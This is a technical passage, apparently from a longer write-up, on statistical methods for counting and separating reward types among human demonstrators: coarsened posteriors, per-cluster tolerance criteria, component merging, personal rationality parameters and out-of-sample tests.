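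SafeBayes is designed to predict the outcome well, and Grünwald and van Ommen didn't use it to count clusters. If its power settled above zero in a mixture that met the conditions of Cai's theorem, the number of components would keep growing. Grünwald and van Ommen say researchers still need to find out how often this kind of failure happens with real data.

### Counting people, not choices

An analyst who wants to apply coarsening to demonstrators first has to decide what n counts. The derivation treats the n observations as independent draws from the population. One person's choices aren't independent draws, because they all come from the same reward. The observation is the person's whole record, and n equals M, the number of people. (In a method that sorts trajectories separately, n is the number of trajectories.)

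Suppose 100 people make 200 choices each and α is 100. Counting people gives ζ = 0.5, and the sample counts as 50 people. Counting all 20,000 choices would give ζ = 0.005, and the sample would count as half a person.

If people face different situations, the analyst should compare the choices the model predicts, given each person's options, with the choices in the data. Miller and Dunson derive a version of this comparison for regression, and it leads to the same power.

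The power applies to each person's likelihood under the whole mixture:

[ w₁ p₁(x) + w₂ p₂(x) + … ]^ζ

Here w₁ is the share of the first type and p₁(x) is the probability of the person's record x under that type's reward. Samplers like Choi and Kim's give each person a cluster label, which picks out one term of the sum, so the analyst can update each cluster's reward from its own members. But with a power outside the brackets, the expression no longer splits into one term per cluster, so the usual sampler doesn't work.

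An analyst can avoid labels by sampling the shares and rewards directly. The 2015 version did this with an upper limit on the number of components. For larger problems, the published version uses an approximation called conditional coarsening, which keeps the labels. Applied to demonstrators, each pass would go as follows:

1. Give each person a type, with probability proportional to the type's share times the full likelihood of the person's record.
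2. Draw new shares for the types, counting each member as a fraction ζ of a person.
3. Update each type's reward, using the likelihood of its members' choices raised to the power ζ.

With 1,000 people and α = 100, for example, a type with 300 members would count as 27 people in the last two steps.

On the simulated mixtures with bumps, this algorithm gave similar results to a slower, more exact one, though its posteriors were slightly too concentrated. It can also get stuck when one cluster needs to split into two, so the researchers split large clusters at random early in each run. If the algorithm finds few types, it is worth checking whether it got stuck.

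Gorsky, Chan and Ma (2020), in *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses*, used a power likelihood in the sampler for a Dirichlet process mixture, partly to stop the number of clusters from growing with the sample. They also replaced the normal components with skewed ones, so coarsening only had to handle the remaining misfit, such as heavy tails. Analysts of reward types could similarly correct the errors they know about and use coarsening for the rest.

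### Weakening each person's record

It would be simpler to put the power inside the sum, on each component's likelihood:

w₁ p₁(x)^ζ + w₂ p₂(x)^ζ + …

The usual labels then work again, but this is a different model. A power inside the brackets weakens every record, as if each person had made fewer choices, without changing the number of people, whereas a power outside effectively reduces the number of people and leaves each record at full strength.

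Raising each component's likelihood to a power is sometimes the right correction. In an earlier example, walkers made a new choice every second day and repeated it the next day, so the likelihood of ten days is the square of the likelihood of five decisions. Raising each component's likelihood to the power 0.5 removes this duplication exactly. The exponent is 0.5 because each choice lasts two days, and it does not depend on α or the number of people.

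Putting a power on each component might also look like a way to correct β₀, because both changes flatten the likelihood. For one choice, the Boltzmann probability raised to the power ζ is

exp(ζβ Q(s, a)) / [ Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)) ]^ζ

while the Boltzmann probability with an inverse temperature of ζβ is

exp(ζβ Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(ζβ Q(s, a′))

Raising the Boltzmann probabilities to the power ζ gives the same numerators as multiplying β by ζ, but different denominators. Suppose the better of two options has an advantage of 1, β is 4 and ζ is 0.25. The Boltzmann probabilities are 0.982 and 0.018. Raised to the power 0.25, they become 0.995 and 0.366, which add up to 1.36. Multiplying β by ζ instead gives β = 1, and the probabilities are then 0.73 and 0.27.

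The denominators depend on the reward, so the difference between them affects what the analyst infers. If someone picks the better option 73 percent of the time, the best-fitting advantage with β₀ = 4 is 0.25. Raising the likelihood to a power below 1 widens the peak but leaves the best estimate at 0.25, whereas lowering β₀ to 1 moves the estimate to 1.

Miller and Dunson make the same point about models in general. Rescaling the powered probabilities to sum to 1 produces a new model with ζ as an extra parameter, and they don't expect it to have the robustness of a power posterior. For the Boltzmann rule, that model is the original with β₀ replaced by ζβ₀.

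### Small and large misfit

Coarsening works well when the misfit is small. Suppose everyone at the original junction has the same reward and a β of 2, but half the walkers have a discount factor of 0.90 and choose the park 67 percent of the time, while the other half have a discount factor of 0.85 and choose it 63 percent of the time. With 200 choices per person, a second type improves the fit by about 0.014 nats per person, so an ordinary posterior would begin to split the population at roughly 430 people. With α = 100, the total improvement can't exceed 1.4 nats, while the penalty for a second type is about 4.6 nats, so the coarsened posterior doesn't add the spurious type.

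The same α would keep a small genuine type. If 2 percent of the walkers preferred the café and went to the park only 30 percent of the time, a separate type for them would gain about 1.0 nat per person, averaged over the whole population. The average is this high despite the group's small size because its members' long records still count in full. At α = 100 the total gain is about 100 nats.

The method does much worse on the earlier population in which everyone shared a reward but half had β = 1 and half had β = 4. With 20 choices each, the spurious second type gained 0.89 nats per person. If one type and two types have equal prior odds, and the shares and choice probabilities have uniform priors, a standard normal approximation to the integrals gives the odds for a large population. They favour the second type by roughly 450 to 1 when α is 10 and 11 to 1 when α is 5, and come close to even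 only when α falls to two or three people.

No such α could preserve a small genuine type in records of this length. Suppose everyone has β = 1, but a tenth of the population prefers the other option and picks the usual favourite 27 percent of the time instead of 73. Giving this minority a separate type improves the fit by about 0.52 nats per person. By the same calculation, the odds in favour of the separate type are only about 25 to 1 when α is 10 and 4 to 1 when α is 5. Lowering α removes support for the genuine minority type before it removes support for the spurious one.

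No α could separate the spurious type from people who really valued the better option four times as much, because both groups would choose the same way and coarsening depends only on how much a type improves the fit.

Shorter records make the spurious type easier to remove. When each person made five choices, the type gained only 0.07 nats per person and needed about 60 people, so an α well below 60 would remove it. The cap limits the number of people but not the evidence in each record, so an analyst who collects more choices from each person needs a smaller α to keep the same error from creating a type.

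Even when coarsening gives the right number of types, it doesn't correct their estimated rewards. For a given number of components, Miller and Dunson expect estimates from the coarsened posterior to have much the same bias as those from the ordinary posterior. In the earlier example where all the walkers were impatient and passed both junctions, a coarsened posterior would still centre near a park weight of 0.86 instead of the true 1.5, though with more uncertainty. That uncertainty never disappears, however many people the analyst observes. This is appropriate because the analyst can't learn from more data how far the model is from the truth.

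Finally, α sets one tolerance for the whole population, although the behaviour model may describe some groups better than others. In simulations with two groups, *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) found that a calibrated coarsened posterior still returned three clusters in most cases tested.

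## Tolerating misfit cluster by cluster

*Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures* (Li and Huggins, 2024) argues that the coarsened posterior's single tolerance fails when the model fits one true group much worse than another, because the poorly fitted group still splits.

They tested this on 10,000 measurements from two equal groups with skewed distributions, using normal components and setting α at the bend of Miller and Dunson's calibration curve. When one group was strongly skewed and the other slightly, the coarsened posterior split the strongly skewed one. When the groups made up 95 and 5 percent of the data, it added an extra cluster in all three combinations of strong and slight skew that they tried. They write in the main text that it did well when two equal groups were both strongly skewed, but in the appendix they report three clusters for that case too. The experiment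 therefore shows that calibrated coarsening can produce too many clusters, but it doesn't clearly show that unequal misfit is the reason.

Unequal misfit across clusters could make α hard to choose. Suppose 80 percent of people share a reward but differ in patience, so treating them as one type loses 0.04 nats per member. The other 20 percent consist of two real types, and treating those as one loses 0.2 nats per member. Averaged over the whole population, splitting the large group gains 0.032 nats per person and separating the two real types gains 0.04. By the rough comparison of gains and penalties used earlier, with one reward weight, the coarsened posterior finds the real types without also splitting the large group only if α is between about 120 and 160. A tolerance applied to each cluster separately could lie anywhere between 0.04 and 0.2 nats per member.

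### A tolerance for each cluster

Li and Huggins call their tolerance ρ and use it to choose the number of clusters K:

1. Fit a mixture for each K from 1 up to some maximum.
2. Assign each observation to a cluster at random, using the fitted membership probabilities. (Always picking the most probable cluster would cut off the tails where clusters overlap, and the data would look wrong even under a correct model.)
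3. For each cluster k, estimate the discrepancy D_k between the data assigned to it and the distribution its component predicts.
4. Choose the K with the lowest loss:

loss(K) = Σ n_k × max(0, D_k − ρ) + λK

Here n_k is the number of observations in cluster k. A cluster adds a penalty only if its discrepancy exceeds ρ, and that penalty grows as data accumulate. The constant λ is small and mainly breaks ties, so the method returns the smallest K for which no cluster's discrepancy exceeds ρ.

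Once the models are fitted, computing the loss for every possible ρ takes almost no extra work. If the analyst has no other way to set ρ, Li and Huggins suggest increasing it from zero and taking the first K that stays best over a wide range of ρ values. This gave two clusters in all the skewed examples and took about one minute per example, compared with 140 minutes for the coarsened posterior. However, the analyst must judge how wide the range should be, which is easier when the correct number of clusters is already known.

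The method can also fail if the fitted models put their components in the wrong places. If the large group in the hypothetical population loses 0.06 nats per member instead of 0.04, splitting it gains 0.048 nats per person overall, more than separating the two real types does. The best-fitting model with three components then splits the large group and leaves the two real types together. That model does not pass with ρ = 0.1, so the method moves on to four clusters, one more than the true number. Li and Huggins's consistency theorem excludes such cases by assuming that every component passes when K is correct.

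### Robust consistency and its gap condition

*Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* extends the idea to other models with hidden structure, under the name accumulated cutoff discrepancy criterion (ACDC). For mixtures, the main change is that the loss no longer weights clusters by size:

loss(K) = Σ max(0, D_k − ρ)

ACDC picks the smallest K that minimises this sum.

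The same paper defines robust consistency as the goal for such a method. Ordinary consistency requires that a model with the true number of components, K₀, can reproduce the data's distribution exactly and that smaller models can't. Robust consistency relaxes the first requirement and tightens the second. Let ρ be the largest discrepancy of any component in the best model with K₀ components. A method given ρ is robustly consistent if its probability of choosing K₀ tends to 1 whenever every smaller model lies at least a certain distance, called the gap, from the true distribution. The gap grows with √ρ when KL divergence measures the discrepancy, although the theorem and the proposition behind it give different constants.

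The proof has two parts. With K₀ components, every cluster's discrepancy eventually falls below ρ, so the loss is zero. With fewer components, at least one cluster must have a discrepancy of ρ or more, because if all of them were below ρ, the mixture as a whole would be close to the true distribution, which contradicts the gap condition.

The experiments compared ACDC with simpler methods, including the elbow method, which stops adding clusters when a new one no longer brings the data much closer to the cluster centres. On 60 simulated data sets with three or four skewed groups, ACDC got the number of groups wrong 18 percent of the time, and each alternative got it wrong at least 40 percent of the time. On 80 sets of mouse cells with between 2 and 16 known types, ACDC was off by 2.4 types on average and exactly right in 15 percent of cases. The elbow method was off by about 3.4 types on average,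 and two specialised programs by about 7 and 31.

The researchers also analyzed the blood cell data that Miller and Dunson had used. A ρ of about 1.16 worked best on all six training sets, whereas the best α for coarsening had varied widely. On the six test sets, ACDC and coarsening both averaged an F-measure of 0.91, and the elbow method averaged 0.95. So a per-cluster tolerance seems easier to transfer from one data set to another, but it didn't produce better clusters here.

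### Measuring discrepancy in people's choices

Neither paper applies the method to human choices, so an analyst would first have to choose a discrepancy. For discrete data, Li and Huggins estimate the KL divergence by comparing the share of observations that take each value with the model's probability for that value. They used this estimate to find the correct three groups in a simulation with 20,000 counts that varied more than the assumed Poisson distribution allows.

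Estimating the discrepancy this way wouldn't work for long trajectories, because almost every trajectory is unique. Suppose 100 demonstrators choose among four actions at random for 40 steps, and the model correctly predicts random choices. The estimated discrepancy would be about 51 nats, although the true value is zero.

Choice frequencies are more practical. For each person in a cluster, the analyst can compute the KL divergence from the person's choice frequencies to the component's predictions, then average over the members. The result is in nats per choice, so it doesn't grow with the number of choices. Sampling error adds about 1/(2T) nats for T choices between two options, or 0.025 for 20 choices, and the analyst should subtract this. The analyst shouldn't pool the members' choices first, because if half the members always went to the park and half always to the café, a component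 that predicted 50 percent for each would appear to fit perfectly.

The next table uses the original junction and puts two equal halves into a single cluster, ignoring sampling error.

| What differs between the halves | Park visits | Discrepancy (nats per choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Patience (γ of 0.9 or 0.6) | 67 and 45 percent | 0.024 |
| One walker's rested and tired days (β of 5 or 1) | 85 and 59 percent | 0.045 |
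| Rewards (weight of 1.5 or 0.64 on the park) | 67 and 30 percent | 0.070 |

The middle row suggests a way to set ρ. If the analyst has watched the same walker on both kinds of day and believes the walker wanted the same things throughout, ρ must be at least 0.045. With ρ = 0.05, the patient and impatient walkers form one type, however many there are and however long their records. The walkers with different rewards form two types. This improves on coarsening, which required a smaller α for longer records.

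However, repeated choices by one person can't be used to measure stable differences between people, such as differences in patience, so a ρ based on them may be too low. It may also be too high if tiredness changes what the walker wants. The analyst could instead give many people the same known goal, for instance by paying them to reach a particular place, and measure how far their choices are from the model's best prediction for that goal. This would capture differences in both β and γ. But people may concentrate harder on a paid task than on an ordinary walk, which would again make ρ too low.

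The tolerance can also hide small groups. If only 2 percent of walkers have the lower park weight, the discrepancy of a single cluster falls from 0.070 to 0.006, and the cluster passes. With ρ = 0.05, these walkers must make up nearly a quarter of the population before the method finds them. The coarsened posterior with α = 100 kept the 2 percent group when each person made 200 choices. The gap condition fails for rare types because leaving them out barely changes the overall fit.

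An analyst who switches to this method also loses the posterior over groupings. A Dirichlet process mixture can estimate the probability that two people share a type, averaged over possible groupings and numbers of clusters. ACDC starts from one fitted model per K and returns one K. The chosen model still gives the probability that each person belongs to each cluster, but these probabilities treat K and the fitted rewards as known. The 2026 paper leaves the variability of the chosen K to future work. Repeating the procedure on resampled sets of people would give some idea of how much K varies, but would not show whether ρ is right.

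### Merging clusters after fitting

Another option is to keep the surplus components and merge similar ones afterwards. R Documentation's *Clustering by merging Gaussian mixture components* describes a program that computes a similarity score for every pair of clusters, merges the most similar pair, recomputes the scores and stops when none passes a cutoff. The program implements several scores from Hennig's *Methods for merging Gaussian mixture components* (2010). Hennig argues that the data can't determine which components belong together, so any merging rule has to depend on a subjective idea of what a cluster is.

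*Combining Mixture Components for Clustering* (Baudry, Raftery and colleagues, 2010) merges the clusters whose members are hardest to tell apart. The authors simulated 600 points in four visible clusters and fitted normal components that wrongly excluded correlations. The model with ten components scored best on the Bayesian information criterion. Merging these down to four gave almost the same clusters as starting from the correct kind of component. But merging leaves the likelihood unchanged, so there was no formal test of where to stop, and their diagnostic plot supported eight clusters more clearly than four.

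Some of Hennig's scores are based on whether the density has a single peak, a property with no obvious equivalent for sequences of choices. But *Model-based Clustering* (2018) points out that scores using only membership probabilities work for any kind of component. An analyst could therefore apply Baudry and colleagues' rule to reward types.

Rules based on overlap have a serious weakness here, because the overlap between two types shrinks as records get longer. One of Hennig's scores is an upper bound on the probability of assigning someone to the wrong cluster. For equal numbers of patient and impatient walkers, this bound is 39 percent after 10 choices each and 0.4 percent after 200. A rule using this score would probably merge the two types after 10 choices and keep them apart after 200, although the walkers are the same in both cases.

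Do, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Dendrogram of mixing measures*, merge components according to the distance between their parameters and their weights, and display every merge as a tree. In their simulations, choosing the number of components from the tree was considerably more robust to a wrong model than standard criteria were. A tree would also let readers see which reward types join first. But its shape depends on what counts as close, and for rewards there are at least three candidates: the reward vector, its direction and the behaviour it predicts. (Merge-truncate-merge, described earlier, uses the first.)

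These can disagree completely. Suppose an analyst assumes β₀ = 1 and finds three clusters with different weights on two features. In each test choice, the better option has one more unit of a single feature.

| Cluster | Weights | Picks the better option (first feature) | Picks the better option (second feature) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | 73 percent | 73 percent |
| B | 2 and 4 | 88 percent | 98 percent |
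| C | 6 and 6 | 99.8 percent | 99.8 percent |

A and B have the closest reward vectors, at a distance of 3.2, but the reward vectors of A and C point in the same direction. B and C are closest in predicted behaviour, with choice rates that differ by 7 percentage points on average.

Merging by vector is the hardest to justify, since the length of the vector mixes strength of preference with β. Merging by direction is better if the analyst suspects unequal β and wants to know which trade-offs people would make. Merging by predicted behaviour is suitable for forecasting, but the result depends on which choices are predicted. For example, if people had to give up a unit of one feature to gain a unit of the other, A and C would both be indifferent and would be merged, while B would choose the second feature 88 percent of the time. The analyst should therefore compare behaviour in the situations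 where the results will be used, and report whether merging by direction gives a different number of types.

Merging clusters can't repair a bad initial fit. *Identifying Mixtures of Mixtures Using Bayesian Estimation* (2015) notes that merged clusters are always unions of the initial components, and gives an example in which two well-separated groups stayed mixed together for this reason. *Mixture Model Averaging for Clustering* (2012) cites experiments in which fitting more flexible components worked better than merging Gaussian ones. For reward types, this is an argument for improving the behaviour model before merging clusters.

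### When noise and values produce the same discrepancy

A tolerance limits how large a discrepancy may be, whatever its source. In the earlier population where everyone's reward gives the better option an advantage of 1, but half the people have β = 1 and half have β = 4, a single cluster has a discrepancy of 0.075 nats per choice. That is slightly more than the 0.070 for the walkers, who really want different things. Any ρ high enough to remove the spurious type in the first population would therefore also merge the walkers' two real types.

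Merging by direction would correctly combine the careful and careless people, who prefer the same option, and keep the two groups of walkers separate, since they prefer different options. But it would also combine people who differ in how strongly they care, since choices alone can't distinguish them from people who differ in β.

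## Modelling differences in rationality directly

An analyst who suspects that demonstrators differ in β or γ can also estimate both parameters separately for each person, so that the mixture groups demonstrators only by reward.

### Personal β and γ in the mixture

The model adds one step to Choi and Kim's and changes another:

1. Each demonstrator i joins a cluster k by the seating rule.
2. Each cluster draws a vector of reward weights θ_k with length 1.
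3. Each demonstrator draws a personal β_i and γ_i from distributions that describe the population.
4. Demonstrator i chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using β_i, γ_i and θ_k.

To see why the weights need a set length, take a choice between two options whose features differ by Δφ and which have no later consequences. The log-odds of choosing the first are

β_i × (θ_k · Δφ)

The analyst can therefore estimate only the product β_iθ_k from the choices. Setting the length of θ_k to 1 splits this product into a direction, which describes the reward, and a length, which becomes β_i. For example, someone with weights of 1 and 0.5 and a β of 4 has a product of (4, 2). The analyst reports a direction of (0.89, 0.45) and a β of 4.47. A person with the same weights and a β of 1 gets the same direction and a β of 1.12. The normalisation changes both values of β but keeps their ratio at 4 to 1.

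Setting the length does no harm here, because β_i is free to match each person's error rate.

Economists often divide all the weights by the weight on cost instead, so that each becomes a willingness to pay. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) proves that this leaves an ordinary latent class model unchanged, as long as no class has a cost weight of zero. Willingness to pay is undefined for a class that ignores cost, and enormous and unreliable for a class that nearly ignores it. Setting the length of the weight vector to 1 avoids that problem.

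β has to vary within a cluster. If each cluster had a single β of its own, β_kθ_k would just be an unrestricted set of weights, and the model would be the ordinary mixture again.

The sampler averages the likelihood over the possible values of β_i and γ_i when it assigns a demonstrator to a cluster. In the first junction example, a tenth walker went to the café all ten times and had a 52 percent chance of opening a new cluster. Suppose the analyst considers β values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 equally likely for this walker and changes nothing else. The record's probability under cluster B rises from 0.028 to 0.23, because a careful member of B could easily have produced it. The chance of a new cluster falls to 11 percent.

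The range allowed for β matters here because a higher β always fits a perfect record better, and only the prior keeps the estimate finite.

### What personal parameters give up

The model gives a low β both to people who make more mistakes and to people who care less about everything, but the difference between them matters if the aim is to learn who would suffer most from losing the park.

Personal parameters can also merge people who accept different trade-offs. Suppose half the walkers at the original junction have a park weight of 1.5 and the other half have a park weight of 3. All of them have a café weight of 1, a β of 2 and a γ of 0.9. The first half choose the park 67 percent of the time, and the second half choose it 97 percent of the time. The second half would walk much further for the park, so these are two real types. But at a single junction, one reward with two levels of β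 fits both halves' choices exactly.

Choices at a second junction, three steps from the park, can separate them if the analyst knows γ. The log-odds there are 0.61 times those at the first junction for one half and 0.84 times for the other. These ratios do not depend on β, which cancels out.

Freeing γ as well requires even more variety. In the earlier delay example, people valued a small item at 1 and a large one at 2, with γ = 0.7 and β = 2. Someone who values the large item at 3, with γ = 0.51 and β = 1.5, makes almost exactly the same choices after delays of one step and five. Their choices clearly differ only at a third delay of ten steps, when the first person chooses the large item 13 percent of the time and the second 18 percent.

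The seating rule also biases the model towards merging. A new reward type has to overcome a penalty, whereas every person already has a β and a γ. When both explanations fit equally well, the model will therefore tend to attribute a difference between people to rationality rather than reward.

### Taste classes and scale classes

Most surveys ask each person too few questions to estimate an individual β, so choice researchers often use a scale-adjusted latent class model, which allows only a few levels of β. Each person belongs to one taste class, which sets the weights, and one scale class, which multiplies all the weights by a common factor. The first scale class's factor is fixed at 1 to normalise the scale. Three taste classes and three scale classes make nine combinations, but the model needs only three sets of weights and two extra factors.

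Magidson and Vermunt introduced the model in 2007. In *An improved latent class (LC) paradigm to obtain meaningful segments* (2018), Magidson applied it to a survey in which people repeatedly saw several of 15 principles for healthcare reform and picked the most and least important. The ordinary four-class model put 39 percent of people in a class whose weights were all small, which made them look like a group with weak opinions about everything.

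With three scale classes, Magidson settled on three taste classes: one stressed value for money, another prevention and family-centred care, and the last equity and quality. The least consistent scale class, with 31 percent of the respondents, was spread across all three, so the model now treated a large apparent type as a level of noise. This model had a BIC of 20,974 with 48 parameters, compared with 21,100 with 59 parameters for the ordinary four-class model (lower BIC is better).

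The data don't settle the number of taste classes, though, because the BIC kept falling as Magidson added more:

| Taste classes | BIC without scale classes | BIC with three scale classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,566 | 22,166 |
| 2 | 21,784 | 21,321 |
| 3 | 21,405 | 20,974 |
| 4 | 21,100 | 20,731 |
| 5 | 20,864 | 20,604 |
| 6 | 20,716 | 20,485 |

Magidson chose three taste classes because the gains began to level off and the fourth class seemed redundant. Adding scale classes to model differences in noise reduced the log-likelihood gain from a fourth taste class from 193 nats to 162, but this was still four times the BIC's penalty of about 40. The number of scale classes did settle, since a fourth level of noise didn't improve the fit.

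The BIC did reach a minimum, at three taste classes and two scale classes, in a study of 3,685 Australian museum visitors by Burke, Burton and colleagues (2010), *The Scale-Adjusted Latent Class Model*. About 27 percent of visitors belonged to the noisier scale class, which had a scale factor of 0.186. If the consistent visitors choose an option over its alternative 90 percent of the time, noisier visitors with the same tastes do so 60 percent of the time.

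As Hess and Train argued, a scale factor picks up anything that raises or lowers the weights together, so a fitted scale class isn't proof of carelessness. That interpretation is more credible when information other than the choices supports it. Karim, Craig and Poteet (2021), in *Does Controlling for Scale Heterogeneity Better Explain Respondents’ Preference Segmentation*, used the time people took to complete a health insurance survey and the time of day to help identify scale classes, and then found four taste classes. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* also used whether a respondent had passed a "dominant task", a question with a clearly better option.

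Such clues can also mislead. Someone may finish quickly because they know what they want or because they don't care. One of Karim's four classes responded to neither the price nor the quality of the plans. Even after the adjustment, such a class could contain people who had no strong preference or who weren't reading.

### Learning from demonstrators of unequal skill

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) models demonstrators who can be systematically mistaken about the reward as well as careless. They all share a true reward θ, but demonstrator i acts on θ + ε_i, where ε_i is that person's error, and has their own β_i. The algorithm estimates θ and every ε_i and β_i together, and its estimate of the shared reward depends more on demonstrators with a high β.

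Again, the choices reveal only a product, here β_i(θ + ε_i). Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward is one of the best-fitting answers but not the only one. Setting the shared reward to zero and putting everything into the personal errors could fit equally well. In the neural-network version of the method, they discourage this by penalising large errors.

They tested the method in a gridworld with 121 combinations of carelessness and reward error, repeating the test with 100 random seeds. For each combination, five simulated demonstrators each supplied 40 trajectories. The learned policies earned 30.3 percent more on average than those from standard inverse reinforcement learning, which treats everyone as one expert. The advantage was largest when demonstrators acted precisely on a wrong idea of the reward. In a test that combined simulated play with human recordings of two Atari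 games, the method improved average scores by 17 percent over a similar algorithm without personal parameters.

These results show that personal parameters can help a machine perform a task with an agreed score. They provide little evidence about types, because the method assumes that all disagreement is error. If half the demonstrators have weights of 1 and 1 and the other half have weights of 1 and −1, a shared reward with weights of 1 and 0 makes the errors smallest. The analyst would wrongly conclude that nobody cares about the second feature and that half the demonstrators favour it by mistake. An analyst looking for types could replace the shared θ with one reward per cluster and keep the small personal deviations, which would also let tastes vary smoothly within a type.

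*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) takes a similar approach to annotators, alternating between estimating each annotator's reliability and estimating the correct answer to each comparison. It assumes that every comparison has one true preference, so annotators who sincerely hold a minority preference can be rated unreliable and given less weight.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) instead gives each annotator their own utilities and sets the noise level to 1 for everyone. This normalisation is harmless for a single annotator, but if an analyst then clustered the annotators by their utilities, a difference in noise could again look like a difference in values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also mentions methods that let β vary with the type of context, which would help with annotators who check facts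 carefully but judge style carelessly.

Some annotators may have no preference for the model to recover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that answers range from stable preferences, through weak ones that people construct during the task, to responses that reflect no preference. In a mixture with personal β, people without preferences should get a β near zero, and their choices then provide little evidence of their type. Suppose two types prefer opposite options, each with an advantage of 1. For someone with a β of 0.3, 20 choices typically give odds of about 2.4 to 1 in favour of the correct type. The analyst should report such people as unclassified.

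### Why behaviour alone can't settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. The Boltzmann rule with a particular β and γ is one planner. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof is to choose the planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

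The theorem implies that the same data allow one type or as many types as there are distinct patterns of behaviour, depending on what is assumed about planners. A single shared reward fits any population if planners can differ without limit. If everyone must have the same planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, each pattern can have its own reward.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and they show that this doesn't help:

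1. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour also generate it, so a program for the pair needs only a little extra code to output the behaviour. The behaviour is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair.
2. With a little more code, a program for the behaviour becomes a program for an absurd pair. In one such pair, the reward is always zero and the person acts from pure habit. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do, and maximises it.
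3. These absurd pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair.

Reversing both the planner and the reward also leaves the behaviour and the complexity almost unchanged. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a walker who likes the park and usually gets what they want from one who hates it and usually gets what they don't want.

The argument assumes a programming language that can express these operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the pair most people would find reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. But the absurd pairs are enough to show that simplicity alone doesn't select the right reward.

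They conclude that analysts need normative assumptions about what counts as a plausible reward or a reasonable planner. No amount of observed behaviour can supply these assumptions. People must share some of them already, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. The Boltzmann rule with a positive β is one such assumption, because it excludes the walker who systematically chooses what they hate. Giving each person their own β and γ relaxes that model slightly. Each further freedom in the planner lets the model assign the same reward to more people, so a very flexible behaviour model can hide real types.

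Evidence about how people decide can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses to only one possible holding. Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards. She may want money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards.

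Knowing whether Alice was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner would settle the matter. So would watching her when she knows Bob's hand. If Bob were sure to lose, she would call if she wanted money and fold if she wanted to please him. A footnote in the paper mentions this kind of test but warns that our judgements about other people already rest on many assumptions.

### Testing a type in new situations

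New situations are informative if the analyst is willing to assume that some things stay the same. Suppose people choose between a small item now, worth 1, and a large item one step later. Group A chooses the large item 83 percent of the time and group B 60 percent. Group A values the large item at 2 and has β = 2 and γ = 0.9. If group B differs in only one of these, there are three possible explanations. All three predict 60 percent after one step, but they disagree about other delays:

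| How group B differs from group A | Chooses the large item with no delay | Chooses the large item after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lower β (0.51) | 62 percent | 52 percent |
| Lower γ (0.60) | 88 percent | 16 percent |
| Lower value for the large item (1.34) | 66 percent | 40 percent |
| No difference (group A) | 88 percent | 59 percent |

If the gap between the groups disappears when nobody has to wait and widens after five steps, that is strong evidence against a separate reward type. Choices after five steps can also show whether group B is just noisier. A lower β moves every choice rate towards 50 percent but never past it, so if group B prefers the small item where group A prefers the large one, the groups must differ in something besides β. With 400 choices after five steps, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 40 percent from 52.

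Changing the time available tests for carelessness. Suppose group B gets more time and a chance to review its choices, and its rate after one step rises from 60 to 83 percent while group A's stays the same. This would count against a separate reward type, provided the extra time hasn't changed what people want. If group B stays at 60 percent, carelessness becomes less likely, although some people may remain careless even with more time.

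Higher stakes are harder to interpret. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the log-odds by ten both for people who make many mistakes and for people who care less, so it doesn't separate the two groups. Higher stakes help only if they also make the people who make many mistakes concentrate.

An analyst who can't collect new observations can refit the model with different values of γ₀, different feature sets and wider or narrower distributions of personal β, and record which people stay in the same cluster. If the model fixes the reward length, the analyst should also vary β₀. They should have little confidence in a type that appears at only one setting.

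Two types that merge at some setting may still be real. Suppose people who wait one step value the large item at 2, people who wait five steps value it at 1, and everyone has a γ of 0.95 and a β of 2. An analyst who sets γ₀ to 0.80 can explain both groups with a shared value of 2.38. Giving everyone a three-step delay would reveal the error. The shared value predicts that both groups would choose the large item 61 percent of the time, but the first group would choose it 81 percent of the time and the second 43 percent. A merger therefore counts against a type only if the setting that produces it is plausible and the merged model also predicts new choices accurately.

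A test on existing data should hold out whole situations rather than a random tenth of the choices, because a spurious type predicts well in the situations that created it. The test should also compare the types with a model that has fewer rewards but gives each demonstrator their own β and γ.

Suppose half the walkers have a γ of 0.9 and half a γ of 0.6, all with the original reward and a β of 2. Each walker passes two junctions, one two steps from the park and the other three. With γ₀ fixed at 0.9, the analyst finds a second type with a park weight of 0.86. At a third junction, five steps from the park, the analyst's model predicts that this type will choose the park 29 percent of the time, but its members do so 17 percent of the time. A model with one shared reward and a separate γ for each walker, fitted to the first two junctions with the café's weight and β known, predicts 17 percent.

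That result would be strong evidence against the second type. If the rival model had failed and the model with two rewards had predicted the new choices, the second type would have gained real support. If both models had failed, the groups might still want different things, but the analyst would have no good reason to trust either model's description of the difference.

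## From clusters to claims about plural values

People use "pluralism" for at least three different claims, and the number of inferred types is evidence for only one of them, even if the types have passed all these tests.

The most ordinary claim is that people differ in what they value. It describes a population, so observations of behaviour can support it.

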